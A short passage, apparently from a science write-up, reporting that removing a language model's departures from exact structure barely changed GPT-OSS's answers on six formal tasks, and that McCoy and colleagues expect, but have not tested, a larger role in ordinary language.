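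Leaving out the departures from exact structure made little difference to GPT-OSS's answers on the six tasks in arithmetic, logic, programming and grammar, but a short symbolic program could do any of those tasks perfectly. McCoy and colleagues expect that the departures may be more useful in ordinary language, where a reader has to combine grammar with judgements about what a speaker is likely to mean. They have not yet tested this.
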